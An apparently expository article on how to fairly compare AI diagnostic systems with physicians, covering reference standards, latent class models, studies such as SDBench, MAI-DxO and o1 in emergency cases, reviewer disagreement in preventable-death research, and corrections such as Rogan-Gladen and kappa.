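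Forcing a panel to choose yes or no can also bias the measured accuracy of a test, as Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) showed with simulations in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*. The pediatricians in *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* could instead label an infection "indeterminate". But when only two of them had reviewed a case, the discharge diagnosis served as a third vote, which would be a poor choice in a study comparing an AI with the treating doctors.

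### Composite standards and latent class models

A composite reference standard combines several tests by a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as infected if either a culture or a PCR test is positive. The rule has to be set in advance, and it can't use the answers being evaluated. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, with independent errors, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If either positive result is enough, the composite catches 96 of the 100 but also wrongly labels about 88 healthy people as sick. If both have to be positive, it wrongly labels only about two healthy people but misses 36 sick ones. Neither rule is right for every purpose. An AI that correctly cleared those 88 healthy people would be marked wrong on them under the first rule.

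Latent class models don't use a reference standard. They treat the true diagnosis as unknown and estimate the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each reader or test, that best explain the pattern of answers. With three readers and a yes-or-no question, there are eight possible patterns of answers. Their shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity). With two readers, there are three independent numbers and five unknowns, so the researchers need outside information.

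The basic version of the model makes the strong assumption that readers' mistakes are independent once the true diagnosis is fixed. Suppose half the patients are sick and each reader is as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. Two doctors agree with each other in 82% of cases, and each agrees with an AI in 74%. Two very different explanations fit these results.

| | Each doctor's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Cases both doctors get wrong |
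|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors make independent mistakes | 90% | 80% | 1% |
| Doctors share many mistakes | 80% | 90% | 11% |

The basic model will select the first row, in which the doctors are better, because it assumes the second is impossible. Testing more patients won't help, because both explanations predict the same pattern of answers. More complicated models allow for shared mistakes, but they need more readers or outside evidence about how often those mistakes occur. For comparing AI with experts, a latent class model is therefore more useful as a check on other methods than as the sole basis for a claim.

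### Scoring under more than one standard

Because every method relies on assumptions, researchers should choose one main reference standard in advance and also report the results under others. Elmore and colleagues found 17 cases in which the panel's consensus differed from the participants' most common answer. When they replaced the consensus with that answer, the results hardly changed.

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their AI under both majority vote and adjudication. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that the AI gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The versions scored 0.952, 0.978 and 0.986 under majority vote, and 0.942, 0.960 and 0.986 under adjudication. The ranking was the same, but the improvement from the first version to the third was 0.034 under majority vote and 0.044 under adjudication.

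Researchers can also report results only for cases on which the whole panel agreed from the start. Those labels are more reliable, but the cases are usually easier, so this also changes the mix of cases.

### A hospital study with panels and ward diagnoses

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses from ten general-purpose AI models with those that ward doctors had recorded at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists decided the correct diagnosis for 300 cases, at a cost of about $40 a case. Each specialist reviewed the record alone, and the pair then agreed on a diagnosis before seeing those of the ward doctors or the AI models. This order reduces incorporation bias but may not remove it, since the record included the ward doctors' notes.

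The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases because the ward and the AI models disagreed about them. The other 139 were roughly a random sample, so they provide the fairer comparison. Three AI judges rated how closely each diagnosis matched the panel's, on a scale from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 3.45 on the 139 cases, the weakest model 3.06 and the ward doctors 2.88. (All three judges were also among the ten models under test, though Bassett and colleagues found no sign that they favored their own answers.)

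The gap between GPT-5.1 and the ward is wider on the study's main score, 3.43 against 2.63, partly because 20% of that score is for the list of alternative diagnoses, which ward doctors often didn't write down. The ten models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's systems would do.

Two senior panels then re-diagnosed the 20 cases on which the AI models and the original panels disagreed most. When the senior panels' answers were treated as correct, nine of the ten models outscored the original panels, which Bassett and colleagues take as evidence that the models were better at diagnosis. This evidence is weak because the senior doctors could see the answers from both the AI and the original panels, which may have influenced them. Cases chosen for extreme disagreement will also include an unusually large share of the original panels' mistakes. Even if those panels had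 been wrong in all 20, that would be less than 7% of the 300 cases.

Rechecking only the disagreements also tends to favor the AI, because nobody reviews the cases where the AI and the panel made the same mistake. In the earlier example, the AI trained on flawed labels was actually right in 80 of 100 cases but scored 88. A perfect review of its 12 disagreements with the reference would find one case where the AI was right, raising its score to 89, but would miss the nine mistakes it shared with the panel. To find those, the senior panel would also have to review a random sample of the cases where the AI and the first panel agreed, without being told which cases were agreements and which were disagreements.

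## Choosing the experts and their working conditions

Researchers also have to decide which experts to test and what those experts may use. *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 83% of a set of puzzle cases. Doctors working from memory solved 22%, and doctors with textbooks and online references solved 36%. A journalist could accurately write that the AI did nearly four times as well as doctors or a little over twice as well, depending on which doctors' score they used.

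Researchers have to choose the experts' specialty and seniority, whether they work alone or in a team, and whether the AI has to beat the average expert or the best one. They also decide what tools, time, pay and information the experts get. The right combination depends on the claim the study makes.

| Claim | Who should take the test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI remembers more medicine than a family doctor | Family doctors, one at a time | Closed-book |
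| AI would diagnose patients better than their family doctor does | Family doctors, one at a time | Usual references, software and time, with the option to refer |
| AI diagnoses rare diseases better than a hospital | Specialists in the relevant fields, working together | Usual tools, colleagues and time |
| AI reads these scans better than anyone | Leading specialists in that type of scan | Whatever helps them most |

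It is easy to test the first claim and then announce the second or third.

### How Microsoft tested its system

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a benchmark called SDBench from 304 consecutive puzzle cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. In most earlier tests, the doctor or AI received the whole case at once. In SDBench, they start with two or three sentences about the patient, then ask questions, order tests, and decide when to commit to a single final diagnosis.

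The gatekeeper, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini), has the complete case file and answers the requests. It releases a finding only in response to a specific request, so asking for "blood work" gets nothing until the doctor names a test. In early trials, many requests were for tests that the patient's real doctors never ran. Replying "not available" revealed that the request was off track, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

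A second model, OpenAI's o3, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. A 4 means the main disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same. A diagnosis in the right general category but with the wrong cause or site gets a 3, which counts as wrong. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would have cost.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs and the last checks the work. Using o3, the system solved 79.9% of the cases in a version that kept costs low and 85.5% in its most accurate version, which combines several panels.

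The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. They started from the same sentences and used the same gatekeeper through a text chat. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI announced a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

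The study's doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI's published score of 85.5% covers all 304. This mismatch probably did not help the AI much, because Nori and colleagues also scored the 56 separately, and the AI systems tended to do better on them than on the full set. Without that separate score, readers could not rule out that all 44 of the AI's errors were among the 56, which would put its accuracy on those cases at only 21%. Leakage is also an unlikely explanation for the AI's results on the 56, because the developers did not look at these cases until they had finished the system, and most of the cases were published after the models' training data ended.

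The other is the judge, since o3 was grading a system that ran on o3. Microsoft's in-house physicians therefore regraded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', and disagreed with the judge on only five of the 112. Kappa was 0.70 for the AI's answers and 0.87 for the doctors', which makes the judge look less reliable on the AI, but kappa drops sharply when nearly every answer belongs in the same category, as the AI's mostly correct answers did. Three disagreements on the AI's answers and two on the doctors' would be enough to produce both figures. In four of the five, the physicians thought the judge had been too strict. Errors like these can't account for a gap of 60 points.

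### Closed-book and open-book testing

Nori and colleagues barred their doctors from using search engines, language models and other online sources because the journal's cases are online, and a search could turn up the published answer. They also wanted to avoid partly testing another AI, since some search engines display AI-written summaries.

The ban on looking things up dealt with a real problem, but it also changed what the test measured. When something doesn't fit, a family doctor is expected to look up the features of a disease that turns up once in a career, rather than remember them. The ban also handicaps doctors more than language models, because the models are trained on a great deal of medical text.

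On October 22, 2026, Science published a later version of the study that tested doctors both with and without references. Doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with them, which cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. If the doctors were otherwise comparable, the closed-book rule explains a little under a quarter of the gap. Critics of the first version were therefore right that the rule made doctors look worse, but most of the AI's lead remained without it. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the fairer comparison and reported that the AI was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

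Open-book scores can be too high if the experts find published answers. Suppose doctors with ordinary references can solve 30% of a set of published cases, but in one case out of ten they find the article with the solution. They will score 37% (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 100%). Unpublished cases avoid the problem. With published ones, researchers can block the journal's website and any page that discusses the case, or give the doctors an offline library. They can also record what each doctor opened and report the results with and without the cases where someone found the answer. If the AI can search the web, researchers have to apply the same blocks to it.

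It is less clear whether open-book doctors should have access to AI. Many could use it in practice, and Nori and colleagues list language models among the tools that the doctors in their study could not use. But a doctor using a chatbot can't serve as the human baseline for that chatbot, so it makes more sense to test doctors with ordinary references and doctors with AI as separate groups. The second group is the relevant comparison for the JAMA essay's prediction that autonomous AI will beat AI-aided physicians.

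The Science version also added more typical emergency department cases, which *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes as drawn from de-identified hospital records and closer in form to discharge summaries. The AI scored 80% on these cases and the physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The AI did about as well as it had on the puzzle cases, while the doctors did more than twice as well as they had on the puzzles without references. The preprint's fourfold advantage therefore depended on using journal cases and banning references, both of which put the doctors at a disadvantage. The AI's 33-point advantage on more ordinary cases is smaller but more relevant to patients.

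The preprint acknowledged that none of the cases in this set involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so it could not measure false alarms. Its cost figures were rough estimates based on US prices and left out the discomfort and risk of the tests.

### Generalists, specialists and teams

The journal's cases range from COVID-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormone-producing tumor. Nori and colleagues recruited generalists because the cases cover so many fields, but they admit that generalists would refer many of these patients. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to send the patient to an oncologist, who then arranges the tests that identify it. SDBench has no option to refer, so a doctor who knew exactly which specialist to call would still get the case wrong.

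Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists. The question can't be answered from their data, but a rough calculation suggests how much the choice could matter. If five doctors each have an independent 20% chance of solving a case, at least one of them will solve it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If references raise each doctor's chance to 36%, the figure is 89%, above the AI's score. Five real generalists would do worse, because doctors tend to find the same cases difficult and because the group has to recognize the right answer when one member suggests it. But specialists would start from a higher individual score on cases in their own field. It is therefore quite possible that a good hospital team would match MAI-DxO on these cases, but nobody has tested this.

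Microsoft also compared a team of five simulated doctors with one real doctor at a time, but this matters much less. The o3 model working alone, with a simple prompt, solved 78.6% of the cases, only about seven points fewer than Microsoft's most elaborate version. The simulated team mainly saved money. It could match o3's accuracy with an average of about $2,400 in visits and tests per patient, instead of $7,850.

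In a study that *Nature* published in June 2026, the AI agent MIRA, developed by Jakob Kather of Heidelberg University Hospital and colleagues, worked through more than 500 emergency cases. Its diagnostic accuracy averaged 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for what the Chinese science news site ScienceNet (2026) calls an expert group of six doctors from different specialties. That lead is much smaller than Microsoft's, although the cases were also different. "Expert group" is ambiguous. It could mean a team that discussed each case and agreed on an answer, or the 78.1% could be an average of six separate scores, which is a baseline for individuals. A team would normally score higher, so beating one would be more impressive.

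Researchers also have to decide whether to compare the AI with the average expert or the best one. Microsoft's system beat both. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 49.3%, more than the best doctor's 41%. But the top score in a group is partly luck. If all 21 doctors had a true accuracy of 20% and each had done 36 cases, the best of them would still have scored about 33% on average. The doctor who got 41% was probably better than the rest, but would probably score somewhat lower on new cases. To compare an AI with the best doctors, researchers should use one set of cases to pick the doctors and another to measure them.

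Seniority is a poor substitute for experience with the kind of cases being tested. Fortune (2025) gives the doctors in Microsoft's study five to 20 years of experience, while the preprint reports a median of 12 years, with a quarter of the doctors having 24 or more. By either account they were experienced, but mostly in primary care, where patients like those in the journal are rare.

### Two internists and 76 emergency patients

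The other widely reported comparison appeared in Science on April 30, 2026, after a preprint in December 2024. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 model. One used 143 of the New England Journal's conference cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). For much of the written part of the study, the researchers used historical controls, the scores of doctors who had worked on the same cases in earlier studies, instead of recruiting new doctors.

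Historical controls are much better than a published error rate because the doctors and the AI at least had the same cases. They are weaker than a new baseline because the instructions, the permitted tools and the graders may all have changed. If this year's graders are six points more generous than the earlier ones, the AI's score will be six points too high relative to the doctors'. If researchers still have the doctors' original answers, they can avoid this by mixing them with the AI's answers and having the same people grade them all without knowing which are which.

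The sixth experiment, which made headlines, used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department to compare o1 with two internists (specialists in adult medicine) at several stages between triage and admission. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without being told who had written them. To check the blinding, the researchers asked the graders to guess whether each answer came from a person or the AI, and most of the time they could not tell.

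At the earliest stage, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, and the two internists did so in roughly 50% to 55%, according to Science's news report, which Human Progress quotes. That is about 51 of the 76 patients for o1, against 38 for one internist and 42 for the other. By admission, when the record contained much more information, o1 scored 82% and the internists 70% and 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. o1's lead over the better internist shrank from nine patients to about two.

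Kristen Panthagani, the emergency physician who had also criticized the AHRQ review's death estimate, objected that the study had not tested any emergency physicians. Readers of NPR's story could easily miss this. In its headline, The Public's Radio said that the AI did better than "ER doctors". Michigan Public ran the same story as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), which is accurate because it leaves out "ER".

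Her objection is correct, but emergency physicians would not necessarily have scored higher. Internists care for patients after admission, and working out the final diagnosis is a large part of their job. Emergency physicians have more practice with the sparse information available at triage, but less reason to name the exact disease. Only testing them would show whether they do better or worse than the two internists.

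Panthagani's other criticism is that emergency physicians at triage are mainly looking for conditions that could kill the patient, not the final diagnosis. Emergency physicians also made this criticism of the AHRQ review. Recruiting different doctors would not fix the problem. If a man with chest pain turns out to have acid reflux, a doctor who sensibly put a heart attack first might still score lower than an AI that guessed reflux. The written experiments included a test closer to what she has in mind, listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The AI was not significantly better than the doctors on that test.

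Both the AI and the doctors in the emergency experiment worked from text. The researchers emphasize that in practice clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of second opinions based on a chart, but it cannot show that the AI would beat a doctor standing next to the patient. It is also weak evidence about doctors in general, because it used two readers from one specialty. Its publication in Science is a good reason to run a larger trial with emergency physicians, and epocrates likewise advises treating such models as an addition to doctors until results from prospective studies are available.

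### Boston patients, Hangzhou doctors

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) did recruit emergency physicians, but from a different country than its cases. Its benchmark draws on 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital, all of which ended in admission. As in SDBench, the test-taker starts with little information and has to order examinations and tests, each at a stated price. Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, worked on a sample of the cases, which the researchers had translated into Chinese and partly adapted to local practice.

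An AI judge scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 against the discharge diagnosis. Wu and colleagues also counted dangerous misses, which are answers that scored 2 or lower in cases of heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection or a few other urgent conditions. These are some of the results for the 307 cases the researchers kept.

| | Average score | Typical cost of tests | Dangerous misses |
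|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicians | 2.70 | $613 | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the highest-scoring model | 3.41 | $105 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model with the fewest dangerous misses | 3.21 | $379 | 22.4% |
| Lingshu-32B, a medical model | 2.68 | $123 | 49.6% |

The physicians had the highest costs in the comparison. Wu and colleagues attribute this to defensive medicine, saying that doctors in China tend to order more tests before they commit to a diagnosis. The design of the benchmark probably raised their costs further. The program charges for tests that the Boston team never ran but returns no results for them, so a doctor with different habits from the Boston team will pay for more tests that provide no information. The prices also come from US Medicare, so a workup that is sensible in Hangzhou can look wasteful on this benchmark.

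Local habits explain the costs better than they explain the low score, since extra tests should, if anything, help with the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Each physician read machine-translated records from an unfamiliar health system, wrote answers in Chinese, and had a different set of patients, so the physicians' scores reflect these conditions as well as their skill. The models had the original English records and a text interface, which suited them.

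The physicians' rates of dangerous misses ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. If the researchers had recruited only the physician with the lowest or the highest rate, they could have reported, respectively, that the best-scoring model was about as safe as an emergency physician or that it missed half as many emergencies. Some of this range must be due to chance, because the published percentages imply an average of only about 31 dangerous cases per physician.

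The study is more useful as a comparison of AI models than as evidence about doctors, and Wu and colleagues treat their physician results as a first step. They plan to have physicians from several hospitals work up the same patients, each using their own language and usual record-keeping. A better baseline for the Boston cases would be emergency physicians from Boston, or at least from hospitals with similar guidelines and equipment. To support a claim about care in Hangzhou, the researchers should have the Hangzhou physicians work up Hangzhou patients instead.

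### Time, pay and effort

A doctor taking a test has less at stake than one treating a patient. Wu and colleagues discarded some of their physicians' work as low quality, including submissions where the physician had ordered no examinations or finished in under 30 seconds. They ended up with 307 of the 400 sampled cases.

Careless answers can lower a baseline a lot. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time when concentrating and 20% of the time when rushing. If the doctor rushes a quarter of the answers, they score 50%, and an AI with a true accuracy of 55% will appear more accurate than the doctor.

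Removing such answers afterward is reasonable, but it can introduce its own bias. Some quick answers come from experts who recognized an easy case, and deleting those would make the experts look worse. The researchers should set the exclusion rule in advance and report the results with and without the excluded answers. They should also remove the same cases from the AI's score, as Wu and colleagues did when they compared the models with the physicians on the same 307 cases.

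It is better to prevent the problem by giving experts enough time and paying them in a way that encourages care. A flat fee per case rewards speed, while an hourly rate doesn't penalize doctors for taking time to think. Adding a bonus for correct answers brings the incentives closer to those in a clinic, where mistakes have consequences. Microsoft set no time limit, but it asked its doctors to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, or about seven hours per doctor. A hospital might spend days on one of these patients. Some of the doctors might have been more accurate if Microsoft had asked them to work carefully through ten cases instead.

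A time limit can still be right when the work is fast. An emergency physician has minutes to triage a patient, so a baseline from physicians given an hour per patient would be too high for a claim about triage. The AI should meet the same deadline, which it will usually do easily. Its speed is a real advantage, and researchers should not cancel it out by giving the physicians time they would never have at work.

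### Giving both sides equal information

Equal information can mean that both sides get the same inputs, or that each gets what it would have in practice. Most of the studies above used the first definition. A text-only test is easy to run and looks fair, but it deprives a doctor of more information than it does a language model. When Wu and colleagues gave several models a picture of the patient's electrocardiogram in addition to the written report, scores hardly changed for nearly all of them. A cardiologist who normally reads the tracing might do much worse without it.

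The two interactive benchmarks also differ in how they handle tests that the original doctors did not run. SDBench invents the results, which avoids revealing that the doctors skipped those tests but makes part of the evidence fictional. The chest-pain benchmark uses only real evidence, so a missing result reveals what the Boston team chose not to do. Both flaws matter more for readers, human or AI, whose approach differs from that of the original doctors.

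When a doctor scores badly on such a test, it can be hard to know why. Perhaps the doctor ordered the wrong tests, misread the right ones or struggled with the chat window. Wu and colleagues found a good way to separate some of these explanations for the models. They ran each model three times on the same patients, once with only the opening information, once with the usual step-by-step requests and once with the entire record at once. The share of the available benefit that a model obtained is then:

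share = (step-by-step score − opening score) / (full-record score − opening score)

In an invented example, a model that scores 2.4 with only the opening information, 3.0 step by step, and 3.6 with the full record has gained half the benefit of the full record. Most of the real models gained between two-fifths and four-fifths.

Nobody tested the physicians on all three versions, but researchers could do this with different patients in each version, so that no doctor sees the same patient twice. If doctors matched the AI with the full record but did worse than it in the step-by-step version, the gap would come from choosing tests or from the unfamiliar interface. If they also did worse with the full record, the case that the AI is better at interpreting the evidence would be stronger.

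Microsoft's next study should avoid some of these problems. According to EconoTimes, the company plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate the same patients independently. These physicians won't have to work through a gatekeeper, and presumably they can look things up and consult colleagues as usual, which would make them a suitable baseline for a claim about care at that hospital.

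## Measuring disagreement among the reviewers who grade

Reviewers who grade experts' answers often disagree about the same case, so an error rate depends partly on who did the grading. In a 2001 JAMA study of hospital deaths, subtitled "Preventability is in the eye of the reviewer", Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer showed how much reviewers can affect the rate.

### Deaths in seven veterans' hospitals

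Two years earlier, the Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 American hospital patients a year. Estimates like this come from doctors who read the charts of dead patients and judge whether better care would have saved them. In *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that he and Hofer wanted to understand what reviewers meant when they called a death preventable, and why they disagreed.

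Hayward and Hofer studied 111 deaths from 1995 and 1996 at seven Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, excluding patients admitted only for comfort care and those with advanced cancer. Thirteen or 14 internists (accounts differ) wrote 383 reviews of these deaths. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the others disagreed. After adjusting for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good health if they had received optimal care.

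Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, including Hofer, reanalyzed the same reviews in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016). Real differences between the deaths accounted for 23% of the variation in the ratings, and some reviewers being harsher than others accounted for 17%. The remaining 60% was inconsistency, including reviewers who reacted unusually to a particular case. The reliability of a single review was therefore 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the ratings contain no noise. After the researchers removed the noise, fewer than 1% of deaths were more likely than not to have been preventable. They didn't adjust for life expectancy, so disagreement among reviewers may explain most of the fall from 6% to 0.5%.

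Noise inflates the rate because truly preventable deaths are rare. Most deaths belong near the bottom of the scale, where a mistaken rating can only go up, and a few mistakes are large enough to push a death over the 50% line. Few deaths belong above the line, so few can be mistakenly rated below it. The reanalysis found the same pattern in 191 British deaths. Reviewers put the typical chance of prevention at about 10%, with the middle half of their ratings between 3% and 28%. Without the noise, the typical figure hardly changed, but the middle half ran only from 7% to 18%.

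Lucian Leape, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine report, objected in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001) that the VA study's elderly veterans don't represent the country, that only 62 of the patients had more than one review, and that the 0.5% rested on about seven patients. These are good objections to a national estimate. The 0.5% can't be a count, since 0.5% of 111 patients is about half a patient, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. Leape also thought it unethical to suggest that an error matters less if the patient would soon have died anyway. Hayward agreed that the short prognoses don't imply that errors are unimportant.

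Another of Leape's arguments is weaker. He said the headline should have been that the VA study confirmed the Institute of Medicine's upper estimate, because the study's unadjusted 6% was close to the 8% in the Harvard study behind that estimate. But both studies relied on a few unreliable reviews per death, so both figures could be too high for the same reason.

The adjusted figure estimates what the average reviewer would say without any noise, but the average reviewer could be wrong. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found no evidence that these ratings do more than rank deaths roughly by preventability, and they argue against using the ratings to count casualties.

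### English hospitals

Later research has mostly found rates below the VA study's 6%. Rodwin, Bilan and Merchant (2020), in *Rate of preventable mortality in hospitalized patients*, combined eight studies and found that reviewers had judged 3.1% of 12,503 hospital deaths preventable. They estimate that this amounts to about 22,000 American deaths a year, including about 7,150 among patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months.

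One of the largest studies covered 100 deaths at each of 34 English hospital trusts, the organizations that run public hospitals. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) recruited 67 experienced doctors, trained them for a day and gave them a structured form. The doctors judged 3.6% of the deaths to be probably avoidable. When two doctors reviewed the same deaths, kappa was 0.45, which is higher than in many such studies but only moderate.

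The rate fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues give other possible explanations. The later patients seemed sicker, reviewers were more aware of orders not to resuscitate, the question about avoidability was worded differently, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticize colleagues. The share of deaths with even a slight suggestion of avoidability changed much less, from 11.3% to 9.4%, and that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers might therefore have seen about as many problems as before but called fewer of them decisive.

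The English health service later required trusts to report such judgments about deaths among their own patients. In the first year, the share of deaths that trusts judged more likely than not due to problems in care ranged from 0% to 13%, according to *NHS ‘Learning from Deaths’ reports*. Some of that spread must come from differences in how the trusts reviewed deaths, so the figures are a poor way to rank hospitals.

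### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers of hospital deaths know that the patient died, and knowing this makes the care look worse to them. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result, while the related hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable the result was.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, for outcome and hindsight bias. Everyone read the same four cases, but the researchers randomly varied whether the patient did well, did badly or had no stated outcome.

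| Case | Called care adequate, bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, doctors who read the bad ending also put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% for those who read no ending. The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no effect. Knowing the outcome may matter less when the care is plainly good.

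Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors showed a similar bias in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025). They gave the same diagnostic decisions an average grade of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 is a failing grade.

None of the 23 studies in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) hid the outcome from reviewers, and most could not have because they selected patients who had died. Knowing the outcome probably inflated the studies' rates of preventable death, although reluctance to criticize colleagues would lower them.

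### One error rate, four reports

An example shows how much the reviewers and the rule for combining their verdicts can matter. Suppose doctors made an error in 50 of 1,000 cases, a true error rate of 5%. Each reviewer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 8% of the sound cases, and reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for calling a case an error | Real errors flagged | Sound cases flagged | Reported rate |
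|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 35 | 76 | 11% |
| Two reviewers both flag it | 24.5 | 6 | 3% |
| Either of two reviewers flags it | 45.5 | 146 | 19% |
| At least two of three flag it | 39 | 17 | 5.6% |

A single reviewer reports more than twice the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged cases contain no error. Rechecking only the flagged cases makes the reported rate too low. A perfect expert who rechecked the 111 flags would clear the 76 false ones but never see the 15 errors that the first reviewer missed, and would report 3.5%. In the English study, too, an expert discussed only the deaths that a reviewer already suspected were avoidable.

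The majority vote of three comes close to 5% here because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. It does worse in real reviews, where some cases are less clear than others and a borderline death is likely to mislead several reviewers at once. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) used simulations based on published studies to show that a three-reviewer majority can overestimate preventable deaths by 50% to 100%.

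### Correcting for reviewer error

If researchers know how often a reviewer makes each kind of mistake, they can work backward from the reported rate. Here sensitivity and specificity describe the reviewer, so in the example they are 70% and 92%. The reported rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

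reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.111 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.031/0.62 = 5%. The same formula also gives 5% for the two-reviewer reports if researchers use the sensitivity and specificity of the combined rule, which are 49% and 99.4% when both reviewers must agree.

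Epidemiologists still use the correction, which Edwards (2026) calls "an elegant solution" in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. But using it requires knowing the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity on cases like those in the study, which researchers can measure only where a better source gives the correct answer.

When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 60% or 80% instead of 70%, the corrected rate would be 6.0% or 4.3%. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 6% or 10% of sound cases instead of 8%, the corrected rate would be 8.0% or 1.8%. If the researchers estimated the 8% from 100 sound cases, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.5% to 15%, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 11%.

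With too few known cases, the formula can give an impossible answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For a film catalog, specificity was estimated from only three known cases, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

There is no better way to determine whether a death was preventable than reviewers' judgment, because nobody can observe whether the patient would have survived with better care. Hayward and Hofer could therefore measure how consistent their reviewers were but not how often they were right.

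### Calculating kappa

Researchers usually report disagreement as kappa. These are the verdicts of two of the reviewers in the example on the same 1,000 cases.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 31 | 80 | 111 |
| First reviewer clears | 80 | 809 | 889 |
| Total | 111 | 889 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 31 + 809 cases, or 84%. Two people who each flagged 11.1% of cases at random would agree on 0.111² + 0.889², or 80.3%. Kappa is the reviewers' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.840 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), or about 0.19.

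This low kappa looks terrible, but it is low partly because nearly all the cases are sound. The same two reviewers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would get very different kappas on a different mix of cases.

| Share of cases with a real error | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 84% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 85% | 0.05 |

Kappa falls as errors become rarer because chance agreement rises, leaving little room to exceed it, and because false alarms make up more of the flags. Reviewers with a kappa of 0.2 on rare errors may therefore be as skilled as those who reach 0.4 on a balanced set, but their individual flags are unreliable.

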